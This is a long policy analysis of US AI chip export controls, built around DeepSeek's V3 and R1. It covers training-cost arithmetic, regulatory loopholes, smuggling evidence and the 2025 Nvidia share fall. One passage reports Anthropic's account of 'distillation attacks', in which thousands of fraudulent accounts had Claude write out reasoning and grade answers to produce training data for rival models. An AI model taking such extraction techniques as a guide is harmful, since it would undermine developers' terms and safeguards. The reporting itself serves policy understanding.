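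The evidence that fits Amodei's argument least well comes from his own company, Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 times the estimate for V3, but it does not take millions of chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips at Horinger achieved 40% of their rated speed, they could complete the run in about five weeks. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, it would cost about $140 million, whereas Amodei had predicted that labs would soon be training models for billions.

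The disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may have needed more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes post-training, so the reinforcement learning stage does not add a large amount on top. Even a run three times as large would occupy Horinger for less than four months.

Two steps in Amodei's argument look weaker as a result. He assumed that labs would put every efficiency gain into larger training runs, yet Anthropic advanced the frontier with fairly modest runs. He also assumed that the number of chips would decide who could train a leading model, but several Chinese companies could probably assemble enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. They may lack Anthropic's methods, which chip controls do not directly protect. Ball wrote when R1 appeared that discovery can be "neither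 export controlled nor monopolized".

But the compute used for the final run doesn't include the experiments that made it possible. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms but said compute was still an important basis for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. McCandlish also expected progress to speed up as AI systems do more of this research, even if training runs hardly grow. Those systems need chips to run, so a lab with fourteen times as many chips can run far more of them.

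Brundage's version of the delay argument has therefore held up better through 2026 than Amodei's. Brundage emphasised experiments and running copies of models, which a wide gap in total capacity affects directly, and he never claimed that China would be unable to build leading models. Amodei's hope for a lasting American lead now depends on whether a large advantage in research and deployment produces models that China cannot match. That cannot be determined from Kaplan's figures or the capacity of one data centre.

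### What would refute the delay argument

The prediction that the controls will work later is hard to disprove, because its defenders can explain either outcome. They can attribute a Chinese lab's success to chips that were bought before the ban, smuggled or rented, and its failure to the controls. Amodei's essay has some of this problem. He took DeepSeek's reported mixture of chips, some legal, some bought before a ban and some probably smuggled, as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise the company would have had only H100s. That inference is reasonable, but almost any mixture of chips would have supported it.

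Amodei's condition that the controls must be well enforced gives defenders another excuse, and so do changes in policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Nvidia had made those sales, a defender could have blamed any later Chinese success on them. Nvidia expected no revenue from the H200 in China, so that excuse is not available for 2026. The rented chips are a better excuse, although a policy that cannot be enforced against renting is weaker than the one Amodei described.

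Defenders of the controls gave rough dates against which their view can be tested. FAI wrote that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach users. Counting from October 2023, the effect should be visible by late 2026. Researchers cited by the Atlantic Council gave a similar period, and Amodei named 2026 and 2027.

The claim about quantity would be wrong if Chinese developers had about as much computing power as American ones while the controls were still in force. That has not happened. The claim that quantity decides who leads would be wrong if the gap in computing power stayed this wide through 2027 and Chinese labs still matched the best American models and could serve everyone who wanted to use them. Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, can help show whether Chinese models have caught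 up. They cannot show how good those models would have been with unlimited chips, so a defender could always say that Chinese models would have been even better without the controls. But Amodei made a stronger prediction, that without millions of chips China would not have the most powerful systems at all. That prediction will have proved true or false by the end of 2027.

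## The view that the rules were badly drawn, not futile

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold openly in China. Some analysts therefore saw V3 and R1 as a test of the American rules of October 2022, which had loopholes, and not of a working ban. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim took this view in *DeepSeek's Lesson*, a RAND commentary from early February 2025. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI policy centre at CSIS, developed it in the CSIS report a month later. All three wanted Washington to keep the controls and fix them.

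### The gaps

Allen gives most weight to the H800. He writes that DeepSeek's success reflects "in large part" the flawed first package of AI chip controls, and government sources told him how the flaw arose. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits. But Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so it can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. It made the A800 by blowing certain fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links without reducing their processing power. The H800 took only minor re-engineering.

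Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, yet it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023, though that includes chips with little use in AI. Lin and Heim also blame the delay. The H800 is the only gap for which they estimate how a quicker correction would have affected V3, though they don't rank the gaps.

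Chinese companies also bought ahead of the rules. High-Flyer had its 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and RAND suggests that this early supply may have helped DeepSeek find its efficient methods. Allen's main example, which he calls "an egregious failure with strategic consequences", is high-bandwidth memory. News of a planned American restriction leaked in mid-2024, but the rule did not take effect until December, and by then Huawei had stockpiled enough for at least a year of production.

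That failure matters for Huawei's chips, but it did not help DeepSeek train V3. Neither did the poor oversight that let the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make chips for Huawei, which is another gap on RAND's list. Lin and Heim say DeepSeek "exploited" this gap, but they also say the company relied on Nvidia rather than Huawei to train V3.

Allen thinks smuggling mattered little at first, because Chinese buyers had no reason to smuggle H100s while they could buy H800s legally. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. He thinks the controls can succeed only if this smuggling is stopped and Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, do not produce a viable substitute for Nvidia's chips. Even then, he expects the controls only to slow China, and he considers an American lead of more than a year or two unrealistic.

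Both works describe enforcement as badly under-resourced. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police American exports of sensitive technology worldwide. Allen argues that the worst possible policy is aggressive regulation with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because the United States then suffers nearly all the downsides of strict controls and gets none of the strategic benefits.

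### The proposed repairs

Lin and Heim wanted Washington to restrict the H20 next, because reasoning models had made inference, the chip's strength, more important. Chinese companies could also use the H20 to get round the new memory rule, which stopped them from buying the memory separately but not attached to the chip. Lin and Heim also wanted BIS to update its rules faster and hire people who understand chip hardware. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) asked for more money, skilled staff, enforcement agents and better data analysis. In his report, he also asked for help from the intelligence agencies, which supported export enforcement during the Cold War.

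The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, proposed two ways to write the new rule. It could restrict every data-centre chip that comes with controlled memory attached, or it could add memory bandwidth to the limits on chips. The second option would be easier to adjust as technology changed. IFP also proposed a technical team to warn the White House of such changes, and lighter restrictions for chips whose country can be verified. The chip would respond to a signal from a server at a known location, and the response time would limit how far away the chip could be.

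IFP also disputes that DeepSeek's use of its hardware was lawful. A separate US rule restricts exports of even less powerful chips for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and IFP thinks the V3 cluster probably exceeded it. If so, the government already had a rule it could have used against the cluster, and the failure was partly one of enforcement, which better drafting alone would not have fixed.

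### What V3 can and cannot prove

A model trained on H800s, which have the processing power of the H100, shows little about what its makers would have done without such chips. It is fairly safe to assume that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* could not confirm this independently, but calculated that the company's methods would produce the reported efficiency on that hardware. The assumption is less safe for R1, since some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained it on H100s.

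If the premise holds, V3 is not proof that a complete ban would fail or that it would work. Some claims by supporters of the controls also go too far. Allen considers it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead in AI without the controls. But he also says the A800 and H800 were good enough to remove the demand for smuggling. In that case, the chip rules had barely held China back before October 2023, and his claim depends on their effect in the seventeen months after that and on the effect of the restrictions on chipmaking machines.

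Lin and Heim offer a more modest counterfactual, writing that if a working rule had been in place earlier, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which implies a run of just under two months. On the same number of H20s, the run would have taken about a year if processing power were the only constraint. To finish in two months, DeepSeek would have needed about 14,000 H20s, and Nvidia reportedly shipped a million of them to China in 2024. The corrected rule would therefore have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but probably not impossible.

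Even a complete ban in October 2022 might not have prevented V3, because High-Flyer already had 10,000 A100s that no export rule could have taken back. An A100 performs about a third as many operations per second as an H800, so together those chips had more raw processing power than the cluster DeepSeek reported. The work would have gone more slowly, because A100s lack the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used to speed up training and the company also needed chips for experiments. Lin, Heim and Allen are right that V3 does not show controls are futile, but better-drafted rules would have done less to stop this model than their argument suggests.

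### Does every control regime leak?

Critics can reply that a perfect ban is not possible, so people should judge the controls by how they perform in practice. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made this case a month before V3 appeared. It argues that whenever officials close a gap, manufacturers have a strong financial incentive to sell China something just below the new limit. When the 2023 rules caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, the company produced a slightly weaker version, the 4090D.

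Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, and the model compared well with open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three quarters of the H100's performance, but Nvidia's rated speeds support RAND's much lower figure. The lower figure helps their argument that good software can make up for weak chips, but it also means that the 2023 rules did not let through another near-copy of the H100.

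In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep high-performance computers from China with a limit on processing speed. James Lewis, who helped negotiate an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, recalls in *H200* that buyers could get round the limit by combining several weaker chips, and that it kept going out of date as chips improved. But he doesn't think all controls fail. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he credited the restrictions on chipmaking machines with setting China back years, and recommended selling China chips but not the technology to make them.

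The controls on machines also had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how SMIC used older equipment to make a phone processor well beyond the level the rules were meant to allow. A control can evidently be useful even if it has gaps. Lewis's comparison is also weaker for AI chips than for ordinary processors. Factories make ordinary processors in the billions, while AI chips go into servers that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which should make them easier to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a September 2026 paper, accepts that exporters could forge the documents involved, but argues that combining several checks would make evasion more expensive.

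The critics are still right to judge the controls by what the American government can actually carry out, and Allen's own reasoning supports them. If strict controls with large loopholes are the worst option, and the government cannot close the loopholes, it should loosen the controls. So the two sides disagree largely about how well the government can administer them.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. The ratio would be twelve if Washington enforced its rules strictly against smuggling and remote access, and stopped licensing the H200. On these estimates, these loopholes roughly double China's supply but leave it far behind. The controls don't explain all of the remaining gap, since American companies would probably have spent more on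 chips anyway.

### Did the October 2023 rule close the gap?

Supporters of the existing rules reply that Washington had fixed the main mistake before V3 came out, and that the controls now mainly needed time. Heim and Huang largely shared this view, although they also wanted action on the H20.

The 2023 rule ended legal sales of the H800, but Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which IFP said was 20% faster than the H100 for inference. They could also rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres. A licence requirement aimed at such rentals took effect only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, in January 2026, BIS loosened its restrictions on chips such as the H200 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy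 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The 2023 rule also restricted sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but even that restriction may have stopped working. Quartz (2026) reported that a gap opened after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce a separate rule on worldwide chip exports. Chinese companies may then have bought advanced chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded that the licence requirement had applied since 2023. So Washington had corrected the mistake that let DeepSeek buy H800s, but its controls still fell far short of a full ban.

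### Evidence since 2023

DeepSeek apparently did not train its later models only on chips that China could legally import after October 2023, which makes them a weaker test. Will DePue examined the published weights of Chinese models in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them leaves traces in the finished model. DePue found that the traces in V3 matched Hopper chips, while those in both versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence.

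This makes V4 poor evidence that Chinese labs can do without the restricted chips. It also suggests that the 2023 correction was not enough. However, DePue's method cannot show where the chips were. DeepSeek may have legally rented them abroad, which would mean the rules had a gap, or smugglers may have brought them into China, which would mean enforcement failed.

Comparing Chinese labs with one another could be more informative. DePue found that the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies still matched Hopper chips. If the labs with Blackwell chips pull ahead of these companies, the chips probably matter, and closing the remaining routes to them should slow the leaders down. If the labs on older chips keep up, the critics have a stronger case, because better rules would block chips that Chinese labs can do without. The labs also differ in talent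 and money, so one or two models would not settle the question.

The rule of November 2026 creates another test. If the controls failed mainly because of their loopholes, Chinese labs that depended on rented chips should fall further behind American ones in the models they start to train after that date, whereas if the controls are futile, the labs' position should hardly change. The test will be imperfect because restricted chips already in China can still be used there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Growing Chinese chip production will make the result even harder to interpret. Rhodium Group expects that even under strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 could be between five and seventeen times, depending on how many chips China can make for itself.

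## How much the models cost to train

Part of Villasenor's argument that the controls backfired depends on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, while Amodei's defence of the controls depends on those figures being unremarkable. The figures can be both. DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check its arithmetic, which is correct. But the famous $6 million is the cost of one training run, and many people took it for the cost of building such a model from scratch.

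### The run that produced V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. According to the report, each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours on H800s, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, so all 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 hours training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 hours on post-training, for a total of 2.788 million.

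The number of GPU hours is more certain than the price per hour. DeepSeek apparently used its own chips, so it did not pay the $2 an hour used in the calculation. At $4 an hour, the same run would have cost $11 million. Using a rental price also assumes that a company can rent 2,048 GPUs for just two months. Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for 50,000 Hopper chips implies roughly $20,000 a chip, so buying the cluster would have cost about $40 million.

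DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million covers only V3's official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to measure how much that part helps.) The sum also leaves out wages and the work on V2, the earlier model on which DeepSeek had tested V3's main design ideas. The post-training figure of 5,000 hours has a smaller gap. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of a model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours cannot have included training that model if it took anything like the 101,000 hours DeepSeek later reported for R1-Zero.

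Some sceptics thought that DeepSeek had simply understated its hours. Epoch AI examined this in January 2025 by working out how much arithmetic the run required, at the usual six operations per active parameter per token (two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it):

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI put an H800's top speed at 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. At that speed, 2.664 million GPU hours would allow about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and the training run used about 23% of that. Epoch AI found this rate unremarkable and thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a model. If DeepSeek had secretly used five times as many hours, its chips would have run at less than 5% of their top speed, which is hard to believe of engineers known for efficient code.

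This check depends on DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens, which outsiders cannot verify, although they can count V3's parameters in the published weights. Epoch AI considered the token figure reasonable and in line with other models of that size.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which regards DeepSeek as a security threat, also accepted the figure of 2.788 million hours. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, its chairman cited internal Nvidia reporting for the figure. The sentence he quoted from Nvidia's records matches one in DeepSeek's own abstract word for word, so the records may not be independent confirmation. More importantly, he alleged that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek achieve its efficiency gains. If they did, some of the expertise behind the low figure came from an American company, and DeepSeek's total leaves out the value of that help.

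### What R1 added

When DeepSeek released R1, it did not disclose what the extra training had cost. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, assuming some 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 problems, 64 attempts per problem, and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. That came to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the main stage, a fifth of V3's pre-training. Epoch AI was least certain about the number of problems and attempts, and thought its total was as likely to be too low as too high.

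DeepSeek gave its own figures in September 2025, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in Nature. It had trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours. Training R1 took the same 512 chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU hours. Producing the examples for one of the later stages took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. It includes R1-Zero because DeepSeek used that model's answers to prepare the first training examples for R1. Earlier trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, are not counted.

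Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about three times too high, and it would have been further off if two errors hadn't partly cancelled out: it assumed too many attempts and too little GPU time for each. DeepSeek used 32 problems a step and 16 attempts at each, which comes to 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. Yet the R1-Zero stage cost about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for it, so each attempt must have taken roughly twenty times as much GPU time as expected. Longer answers and idle chips could both explain the difference. This kind of training was cheap because DeepSeek did little of it, and a lab that wanted to do a hundred times as much would need many more chips.

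News reports made R1 look cheaper than it was. A Reuters story carried by CTV News mentioned the 80 hours spent training R1 but not the 198 hours spent training its precursor, R1-Zero. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of making the model at $300,000, although the article later mentions about $6 million for the base model, V3. Including V3, the total comes to about $5.9 million.

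### What the company spent

Eleven days after R1 came out, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure wrong and compared it to quoting the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product.

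DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 does not contradict the $1.6 billion estimate, because the two measure different things. The first is the price of renting 2,048 chips for two months. The second is the estimated cost of buying all the servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, which the two companies use for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. Those servers remained in use after V3 was finished, so counting their full cost towards V3 would be as misleading as counting none of it.

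SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending is much less certain than DeepSeek's GPU hours, because it depends on how many Hopper chips the company had access to, which SemiAnalysis believed was about 50,000. SemiAnalysis was more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The $500 million alone is about ninety times the reported cost of V3.

Research accounts for part of the difference. One of DeepSeek's main inventions, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record of a conversation that a model keeps in memory while it answers. Patel and colleagues reported that it cuts this memory by about 93% and took a whole team several months to develop. V3 uses the method, but its 2.788 million hours exclude the experiments that led to it.

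Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek left the computing effort out of its first R1 paper because the number would have shown that it owned more GPUs than it wanted to admit. The revised paper's figure of 512 chips does not suggest this, though it also comes from DeepSeek.

A company's total spending is best compared with another company's total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If SemiAnalysis's figures are roughly right, DeepSeek in early 2025 was well equipped by the standards of a year or two earlier, and far from the low-budget operation described in popular accounts. But Anthropic now spends almost four times as much in a quarter as SemiAnalysis's two figures for DeepSeek combined.

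### Was V3 unusually cheap?

American labs usually keep their training effort secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged when Anthropic disclosed its own in December 2026. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need, according to IT之家. Some of the supposed gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals may therefore have come from overestimates of the rivals' compute.

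A fair comparison also has to allow for time, since training costs were falling for everybody. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast, using 1,324 test scores from 179 models. Few tests can distinguish both weak models and strong ones, so they fitted a formula that puts all the models and all the tests on one scale. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a more able model should score higher. They then related ability to the amount of compute used in training:

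ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used a single recipe at several sizes within each family. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k differs considerably among the three families, and the plausible yearly reduction in compute ranges from none to a factor of 50.

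The table applies the sixfold rate to three American models. It prices Meta's 30.84 million GPU hours at $2 each, like DeepSeek's, and uses $30 million as an example of the "few tens of millions" that Amodei gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OpenAI figure comes from a 2023 remark, quoted by CTV News, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said training had cost "much more" than $100 million. This assumes that he meant GPT-4, released in March 2023.

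| American model | Training cost | Time before V3 | Expected cost of an equal model by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | About $62 million | 5 months | About $29 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | About $30 million | 9 to 12 months | $5 million to $8 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Over $100 million | 21 months | Over $4 million |

Compared with Claude, V3's $5.6 million is almost exactly on trend, even without Amodei's extra allowance for V3 being the weaker model. The GPT-4 row needs a correction because V3 was roughly as good as OpenAI's later GPT-4o, which Ho and colleagues score 0.17 higher than the original GPT-4. By their formula, that improvement takes 2.75 times the compute, which raises the expected cost to about $12 million and makes V3 cheaper than the trend by a factor of two or more. These estimates are rough because the trend is for compute, not money,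 and Altman's figure may include more than one final run.

V3 looks extraordinary only in comparison with Llama. An elevenfold saving in five months is more than even the fastest published rate would predict. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability had been falling 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold a year, the saving over five months would be about 5.5-fold, half of what the comparison with Llama shows.

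Llama 3.1 is probably a poor basis for comparison. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the high estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was due mainly to Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI. Many people believe the developers of both models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any competent lab that came next would have seemed to make a large advance. Epoch AI made a similar point about an earlier, smaller Llama model, which took about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse. It attributed the difference to design improvements that Meta's model lacked.

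Epoch AI thought that most of the gap between R1's price and o1's came from OpenAI's large profit margin, since DeepSeek was charging little more than its costs. Epoch's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. Outsiders cannot verify this estimate without the labs' own figures, but it fits the comparison with Claude.

### Answers borrowed from American models

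These sums cover only the computation that each developer did itself. If DeepSeek also trained its models on answers from American models, its rivals had paid for part of the work. Companies often use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, as DeepSeek did when it made six small models from R1. American labs object when competitors distill their models, and their terms of service forbid it.

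OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's data had come from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded in September 2025, in documents that accompanied the Nature paper. Its researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They wrote in the paper that they had pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

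DeepSeek's denial is believable for reasoning. R1-Zero learned from automatic checks on its answers and had no worked examples to imitate. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. How much V3 gained from the OpenAI answers on the web is less clear, because DeepSeek did not measure it. Other developers who train on web pages get the same accidental benefit.

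The accusations made in 2026 are more serious, but they do not show how DeepSeek made V3 and R1. In a February memo to the House Select Committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The Taipei Times story adds that OpenAI had detected new, disguised methods of getting round its defences and believed DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successor.

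Eleven days later, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce training material for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers, so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It did not publish the underlying records or the dates of DeepSeek's requests, and it did not connect the requests to V3 or R1.

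By April 2026, some people in Washington were treating it as settled that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to make R1 too. Yusuf Mahmood said so in written testimony to the House Select Committee, and added that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data. The paper does describe outside material, such as programming contest problems. But DeepSeek named its own models as the source of R1's reasoning examples, so the paper does not support the charge.

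If DeepSeek did use the outputs of American models, its GPU hours would stay the same. About 96% of V3's hours went on pre-training, where the number of operations depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, regardless of who wrote it. Training on those outputs could have made the finished model better for the same money. The $5.576 million would then be the cost of following a leading lab closely, and a poor guide to the cost of reaching the same level first. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their trend for the related reason that a model's own training run does not include the compute that went into its teacher.

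A small amount of good data can make a large difference in post-training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to finish training R1, and the same examples were enough to make its six small models capable reasoners. A set of 150,000 answers from Claude would be nearly a fifth the size of that dataset, though tiny compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of web text. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in a memo described by ASIS International that distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

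Anthropic argues that people wrongly take the quick progress of Chinese labs as evidence that export controls do not work, when much of that progress depends on American models. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for restricting them. The first argument is sound if the copying was extensive. The second is weaker. A lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects, but fewer than it would need to reach the same ability alone, so distillation also makes chip controls less effective. Better control of accounts would address the copying more directly.

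### Which arguments about the controls survive

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3's training run is probably accurate, and it supports the claim that chip controls cannot stop a capable lab from training one near-frontier model. It gives much less support to Villasenor's view that scarcity drove DeepSeek to methods that richer labs had missed. If DeepSeek had found such methods, V3 should have cost much less than the general fall in training costs would predict, but that was true only in comparison with Llama. The figure also does not show that Chinese labs can manage with few chips, because it excludes all the experiments that made the run possible.

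Training R1 from V3 cost $294,000, which shows how little chip controls can do once a strong base model exists. The two main stages used 512 GPUs for less than twelve days. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, any group with that many chips and enough skill could attempt something similar without paying for pre-training. But the low cost also fits Amodei's explanation that R1 arrived while the first gains from reinforcement learning were still cheap. Later reasoning models can't be assumed to cost as little, because labs use far more reinforcement learning to train them.

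SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate, if roughly right, undermines the popular claim that DeepSeek made expensive hardware unnecessary. Export controls can slow down a lab that needs a large stock of chips for its research. But the estimate is also embarrassing for the people who wrote the rules, because a Chinese company built up that stock while the controls were tightening. Patel and colleagues blamed this on the delay in imposing the controls, which agrees with Allen's account of the H800. Their lower limit of $500 million would lead to the same conclusion.

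## What the stock market inferred about demand for chips

On Monday 27 January 2025, many investors took DeepSeek's reported training cost of $6 million as a reason to expect lower sales of AI chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. The Edge Singapore put the previous record at about $279 billion, set in September 2024.

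Shares in other companies that depend on AI data centres also fell, with Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer each losing at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. Investors were worried about AI hardware rather than the economy. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 1.5%, and much of that was due to Nvidia's own weight in the index. The Dow Jones index rose 0.7%, and most American shares gained, according to Milwaukee Independent.

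Investors' reasoning matters for export controls because the claim that the controls are futile often rests on the same premise, that a few thousand older chips are enough to build and run a leading model. If that is true, denying China more chips achieves little. But if cheaper AI increases demand for chips, a country that cannot buy them loses more as methods improve.

### Why the reaction came late

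Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. That was a month after DeepSeek published the cost of V3 and a week after it released R1. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, draws on market commentary to explain the delay, saying that investors reacted only after the first figures on R1's use and the first outside analyses had circulated. This is plausible, because a little-known company's cost claim is more credible once other people have tried the product, and V3 alone had not matched OpenAI's best reasoning model.

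Specialists were less surprised. Patel and colleagues had been writing about DeepSeek for months. They also pointed out that a month before R1, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model that they considered about as good. Google's release caused no panic, perhaps partly because nobody was surprised that Google could build such a model. This suggests that the fall in Nvidia's shares reflected a sudden burst of attention as well as new information about costs.

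In December, as Patel and colleagues recalled, people worried that adding computing power had stopped making models better. By late January, they worried that improving models took too little computing power. They treated both as bad news for Nvidia.

### From cheap training to fewer chips

Analysts forecasting chip sales had assumed that leading models would remain very expensive to train and run. If DeepSeek could do the same work for a small fraction of the money, those forecasts looked too high, and so did the spending plans of the companies building data centres. But this follows only if demand for AI stays roughly the same when AI becomes cheaper.

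The usual counter-argument is the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap steam power had so many new uses. The same could happen with AI chips, and a simple formula gives the condition. Suppose that better methods let each chip do *g* times as much work, and that the price of the work falls by the same factor. Suppose also that a 1% fall in price leads customers to buy about *e*% more work. The number of chips they need then changes by a factor of

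g^(e − 1).

If efficiency rises tenfold, the world needs about a third as many chips when *e* is 0.5, the same number when *e* is 1, and about three times as many when *e* is 1.5. Whether the Jevons paradox holds therefore depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which nobody could have measured in January 2025 for uses of AI that did not yet exist. Customers can also take time to respond, so sales might dip before they rise.

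Patel and colleagues thought that people were exaggerating the Jevons argument, but that it was closer to the truth than the idea that the world suddenly had too many chips. Four days after the crash, they wrote that demand for DeepSeek's models was already pushing up the price of H100s and H200s. A few days of higher prices are weak evidence of what would happen over the following years, but they also cited a longer record. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had fallen 1,200-fold, while labs had kept spending more to get better models. Amodei expected labs to put the savings from DeepSeek's methods into better models too.

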